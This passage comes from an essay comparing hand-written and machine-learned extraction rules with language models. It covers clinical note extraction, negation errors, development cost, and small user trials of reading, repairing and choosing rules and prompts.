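The same researchers also looked for complications, such as a narrowing of the gut. The rules did as well as GPT-4, although this task seems to require more medical judgement. On 150 notes labelled by two experts, the rules had an F1 score of 92% and GPT-4 had 90%. Such complications have names that a rule can look for. However, the system relied on a BERT network for the step that depended most on context, which was deciding whether a sentence denied the complication. The network did this better than the rules the researchers had tried, but it made this step the least readable part of the system.

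Negation causes trouble because the word that cancels a finding can take many forms and appear some distance away. Early in tuning, VTExt wrongly reported shortness of breath for a patient who "deneis" it, because the rules did not recognise the misspelling. It also reported chest pain when a doctor had prescribed tablets "as needed" for chest pain. After tuning, it still could not handle "SOB not resolved", in which "not" cancels "resolved", so the patient is still short of breath. Such errors can make people stop trusting a system. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026) warns of a "cry-wolf" effect when up to 40% of the terms highlighted in radiology reports are false alarms.

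Language models make mistakes with negation too. Yoshihara and colleagues found that many of their model's errors involved lists such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative", where even a doctor may be unsure whether "negative" applies to both symptoms. Better handling of negation also doesn't always help rules much. *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection* (2026) reports that adding negation rules to keyword rules for detecting patients' parole or probation status raised the macro-F1 from 51% to 61% on artificial notes, but only from 76.5% to 77.6% on real notes from Veterans Affairs. A language model given a few examples scored 87.0% on the real notes.

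In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (2026), regex rules outperformed a Mistral language model at updating records of physical activity from free-text notes. But the scores are hard to interpret because the human annotators often disagreed about the right answer, with an F1 of only 52% between them. *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* (2026) found that a carefully prompted language model did best overall on cancer patients' notes, but rules were competitive for some side effects, including heart failure. Trained classifiers struggled with heart failure because notes often mention only indirect signs, such as swollen legs.

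### Tuning and the cost of development

The gap between rules and language models can widen on notes that the developers have not seen. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems built at a memory clinic in Bonn to identify patients who might receive lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. One extracted the relevant facts with regexes, word lists and rules for negation. The other used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model run on the hospital's own computers. Both passed the facts to the same written eligibility rules, so a person could follow the last step in either system.

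On the 97 reports used for development, the regex system classified 90% of the patients correctly and the language model system 96%. On 99 new reports, for which two clinicians had agreed on the answers, the figures were 80% and 94%. The regex system's larger drop suggests that its regexes fit the development reports too closely.

Even the new reports came from the same clinic. The studies in Japan and New York also didn't test their systems at an outside institution, so they can't show which approach would transfer better. Both studies used language models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

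The amount of development work has also changed since Chiticariu and colleagues argued that researchers underestimate the work behind machine learning. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that their rules for complications took about two months of full-time work and those for age at diagnosis another two weeks, while the GPT-4 prompt took about a day. Rules still need less computing to run, which matters when a hospital has millions of reports. For a study of a few thousand notes, that saving is unlikely to justify two months of a developer's time, unless a language model writes most of the rules.

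## Experiments on whether people can read and repair the rules

An organisation that accepts lower accuracy in exchange for rules expects its staff to be able to read and fix those rules. Researchers have tested whether people can do so in only a few small trials.

### Two hours on the rules for one relation

Vacareanu and colleagues asked two domain experts to improve their soft matcher's rules for the Few-Shot TACRED relation between an organisation and its parent company. The researchers chose this relation because it was fairly common in the development data and their system did badly on it. Each expert had up to two hours to add, change or delete rules. One made 34 edits and the other 43, and more than half of these were deletions.

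Some of the original rules were far too specific. One required the words "taken", "operating" and "brandname" on the grammatical path between the two organisations. The experts' rules were more general, such as this one for an organisation described as "a subsidiary of" another:

`[ne=org]+ >appos subsidiary >nmod_of [ne=org]+`

The network tends to give general rules higher similarity scores, so the researchers also tested this relation with a threshold 0.1 higher than before.

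| Rules | F1, original threshold | F1, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Edited by expert 1 | 19.4% | 31.8% |
| Edited by expert 2 | 19.8% | 34.0% |

The unedited rules have the same score and margin of error (±1.39) in both columns. A stricter threshold would almost certainly have changed some matches, so the researchers probably ran the unedited rules only at the original threshold. If so, only the gain of about 4 points in the first column is clearly due to the editing. The stricter threshold might also have improved the unedited rules by removing false matches, or made them worse because their similarity scores were already low.

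The need for a new threshold also shows a risk of soft matching. The experts could read their new rules but could not tell from the wording how many more sentences the network would match.

In a similar trial with exact matching, Singh and Blanco edited the rules themselves. Each spent two hours on the rules for a person's date of birth. They deleted rules such as `[entity=person] [tag=VBN] [entity=date]`, which accepts any past participle between a person and a date and so would match "Smith, elected in 2009". They also widened a rule based on "born" to accept "birth".

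| Rules for date of birth, one-shot | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.7% | 50.8% | 18.7% |
| Edited by person 1 | 62.0% | 81.1% | 69.7% |
| Edited by person 2 | 81.7% | 40.7% | 52.7% |

The gains are much larger than the margins of error, which are 6 to 13 points for F1. One of the two editors improved both precision and recall, while the other gave up some recall for very high precision. An organisation could choose between these results according to which mistakes harm it more.

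This relation is among the easiest, though, because most sentences that give a date of birth use the word "born". Someone who had never seen the generated rules might have written a good set in ten minutes. The trial had no group that wrote rules from scratch, so it can't separate the value of editable rules from the value of having an expert write a few obvious ones. The same doubt applies to the parent-company trial, because its system could use each added rule in every episode and so no longer worked from the support sentences alone.

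### Repairing rules by describing the fault

RuleChef users can leave the editing to the language model. RuleChef's developers read the rules it had learned for court cases, found three faults and wrote one sentence about each. For example, to stop the quantity rule from matching case numbers, they told the model never to treat two numbers separated by a slash as a quantity. The model then revised the rules in two calls, which took 92 seconds.

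| Entity type | Feedback given | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7% | 35.6% |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| People | Yes | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Dates | No | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4% | 37.7% |

Only the gain on quantities is convincing. Repeated runs of RuleChef differ by about 3 points, so another round of repairs might not reproduce the small gains on codes and people.

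The 2.7-point drop on demographic details is no larger than that variation, but the rules are deterministic, so the drop can't come from chance in running them. Either the model changed a demographic rule that nobody had complained about, or a revised rule for another type now takes precedence where the two overlap. RuleChef accepts a patch if either F1 on the held-out texts does not fall or precision rises, so a patch can pass while making results for one type worse.

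The rules may well be easy to change, but a language model that rewrites several at once can undo that advantage. Someone who changed only the quantity regex by hand would at least know that the text of every other rule was unchanged.

### Choosing rules by their results

Both two-hour trials relied on editors who could read a specialised rule language. Vacareanu, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Human-machine Interface for Few-shot Rule Synthesis for Information Extraction* that most people who need information extraction know neither such a language nor the grammatical notation behind it. Their interface for OdinSynth therefore lets users judge a rule by what it extracts.

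A user looking for city names might find a sentence about the mayor of Tucson and highlight "mayor of" as the context and "Tucson" as the answer. OdinSynth then proposes a rule, here "mayor" followed by a preposition and one or more proper nouns, and lists the rule's matches in a large text collection. The user accepts the rule or asks for another.

Six users made three rules for each entity type they worked on. They made each rule from a single example and rejected at most a few candidates. They then checked the 20 names that each rule found most often. Precision was 85% for cities and organisations, 77% for people, 75% for capitals, 72% for actors and 63% for academic institutions.

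These are good results for one example and a few minutes' work, but the users graded their own rules, and nobody measured recall. A rule that finds cities only after the words "mayor of" could score 100% on this test while missing nearly every city in the collection. The trial also provides little evidence about whether people can read rules, because the interface was designed so that users didn't need to read them.

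### Rules, prompts and labels in equal time

None of these trials included a comparison group that spent the same time repairing a prompt or a trained network, so they show that someone can improve a poor set of rules, but not that rules are easier to repair than the alternatives.

An experiment on social media filters comes closest to filling this gap. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates. Each participant imagined running a YouTube channel and marked 100 comments on videos about gun control as "keep" or "remove", which became that person's own test set. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

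- With the rule tool, they listed words and phrases and combined the lists, for example to remove comments that contained both an insult and the name of a party. A language model suggested similar words.
- With the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 applied the descriptions.
- With the labelling tool, they marked more comments, and a simple classifier learned from a network's sentence vectors.

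| Lead of prompts over rules | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 15.5 points | 13.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Recall | 27.7 points | 27.0 points | 23.2 points |
| Precision | 3.1 points | −1.6 points | −2.3 points |

Prompts clearly led in F1 and recall throughout, while the differences in precision were not significant. The prompts stopped improving early, reaching 95% of their best F1 within about five minutes on average. The rules were still gaining recall when time ran out. If the gap had kept closing at the same pace, the rules would have caught up after another 20 minutes or so, but the pace could easily have slowed.

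The prompts' higher F1 was less of an advantage than it sounds, because overall accuracy was practically the same for both tools. On average, participants had marked 35 of their 100 comments for removal, so 23 points more recall means the prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay level, they must also have removed about eight more harmless ones. A user who hates abuse would accept that trade-off, but one who worries about silencing people might not.

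The labelling tool is the experiment's closest equivalent to retraining a neural model. After 15 minutes, its F1 was 3.6 points lower than that of the rules, which could be chance, and its precision was 9.7 points lower, which probably isn't. So non-programmers did at least as well with word lists as with a classifier they taught from examples.

However, the participants built new filters rather than repairing existing ones, and their word lists were much simpler than rules that use grammatical structure. A direct test would give people the same faulty classifier in three forms (a set of rules, a prompt and a trained network) and equal time to fix the same errors in each.

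### Understanding an error without being able to fix it

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to explain one comment their filter had wrongly removed and one it had wrongly kept. Participants understood mistakes better with rules than with the other two tools. The rule tool helped by highlighting the phrase that had triggered each removal. When participants used the labeling tool, they could not tell which of their labels had caused a mistake.

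Understanding a mistake did not always let participants fix it. They could add a spelling variant that a rule had missed. But one participant, who wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations, listed insults and organisations and found that comments often contained both without the insult being aimed at the organisation. The founder rule solves this kind of problem with grammatical links, which these participants did not have. Precision barely improved with any of the tools in the later minutes, partly because people found refining old categories harder than adding new ones, and preferred to add.

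### How many rules a person can manage

None of the trials varied the number of rules to see when readers get lost. Researchers more often set a limit and assume it is low enough. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), for example, kept the lists in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* below 20 rules, with at most two conditions per rule. RuleChef's rule sets ranged from 9 to 126 rules, and its developers did not test whether anyone could predict what the sets would do.

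In the editing trials, the experts working on the parent-company relation made one edit about every three minutes if they used their full two hours. At two hours per relation, covering all 41 relations in TACRED would take about 82 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

Interactions between rules may be harder to follow than the individual rules. Any two rules can overlap or conflict, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. Nine rules make 36 pairs, 38 make 703, and 126 make 7,875. Nobody would check all of these by eye, and most pairs never interact, but the drop on demographic details suggests that even a fairly small set can have side effects its owners did not expect. An easy way to measure how much size matters would be to give readers sets of 10, 40 and 120 rules, each with one planted fault, and time how long they take to find it.

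### How much accuracy people would give up

Pan and colleagues asked people directly how much they valued an explanation. Their companion rule list resembles a cascade, except that the user decides in each case whether to accept the rule's answer or the opaque model's. In an example about juvenile delinquency, the first rule covers 83.7% of the cases and is as accurate on them as the opaque model, at 93.3%. The next three rules cover another 16% and are 4 to 19 points less accurate than the model. Always following the four rules would lower overall accuracy by only about 1 point, but a person whose case falls under the last rule would have a 52% chance of getting a right answer instead of 71%.

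For the survey, 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, each answered 12 questions about income, credit and reoffending. In each question, they saw a rule and an opaque model with their estimated accuracies and chose which one they would use. The researchers discarded ten responses that failed a check. About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the opaque model. When it was 5% less accurate, about a fifth of the participants switched to the opaque model, and when it was 25% less accurate, at least 30% still chose the rule.

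The losses are relative, so if the opaque model is right 90% of the time, a 4% loss lowers accuracy to 86.4% and a 25% loss lowers it to 67.5%. On the five banking intents, using CLIPPER's best rules instead of a prompted language model would mean a relative loss of 6%. Judging by the survey, between a third and three-fifths of people would accept that. RuleChef's rules would mean a 38% loss on the same intents if unanswered queries count as errors, which is larger than any loss in the survey.

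The participants had nothing at stake, and stating a preference is easier than living with wrong answers. The sudden fall between 4% and 5% also looks odd, and with only 18 questions, it may reflect a particular unconvincing rule more than a real limit on what people will tolerate. The data were also tables, where a short rule about age or income is easier to judge than one about grammar.

The filter experiment offers some evidence from text. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the three tools just after using them, and no tool was significantly more popular than another, even though prompts had a higher F1. One participant acknowledged that prompts caught more, but added, "I just like the transparency of rules more." Others preferred rules for blocking one specific topic, such as a bombing that had affected them personally. Transparency was one of several reasons, because the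 tools also differed in effort and in how many offensive comments people had to read. Participants reviewed an average of 127 comments while writing rules and 53 while writing prompts.

### Editing a prompt instead of a rule

Supporters of language models can reply that users can edit prompts too. A prompt is in plain English, so anyone can read it, and a user can correct the model by adding a sentence. Writing prompts takes less training than writing in a rule language, and the filter experiment suggests that it gets better results in the first 15 minutes.

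Vacareanu and colleagues answer that a rule fixes exactly how far it generalises, while nobody can be sure how broadly a model will interpret a prompt. One participant in the filter experiment found that a prompt about harmful descriptions had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still let it through. Adding the comment's exact wording to a rule guarantees a match. Some participants ended up writing rule-like prompts that listed insults to remove, hoping the model would catch misspellings without extending the list to other words.

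Revising prompts also had erratic effects in *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025). Twenty people, most of them familiar with language models, each wrote a prompt for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about Covid on a five-point scale. They looked at the results, revised the prompt at least four times, and then labelled 50 tweets by hand so that the researchers could score every version. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% for the first prompt to 55.3% after four revisions. Nine people's prompts improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same.

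That is roughly what one would expect if the revisions had no consistent effect, but several features of the experiment made improvement hard to achieve or detect. The participants had no correct labels to check their revisions against, and they disagreed with one another about the sentiment of the tweets. The test set had only 50 tweets, so a single tweet changes accuracy by 2 percentage points. He and colleagues also had no group that revised rules under the same conditions, and such a group might have done just as badly. The editors in the two-hour trials had an advantage because they started from rules with obvious faults.

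Both experiments with prompts used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models follow instructions more closely, so some of the odd behaviour has probably disappeared. A builder can also make prompts behave more like rules by writing one for each category and running the prompts separately. Wang and colleagues did this in their tool, so editing the prompt about threats could not affect the prompt about insults, and users could see which prompt had removed a comment.

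The effects of a rule edit are not fully predictable either. A person who adds "shoot" to a list of threats knows that every comment with that word will now match, but may not think of comments about photography. With both rules and prompts, it is safest to run the old and new versions on the same texts and read the cases where the answers differ. At the speeds measured for RuleChef on court cases, this check would take about a minute for 100,000 passages with rules, and 42 hours with a prompted language model that handled them one at a time.
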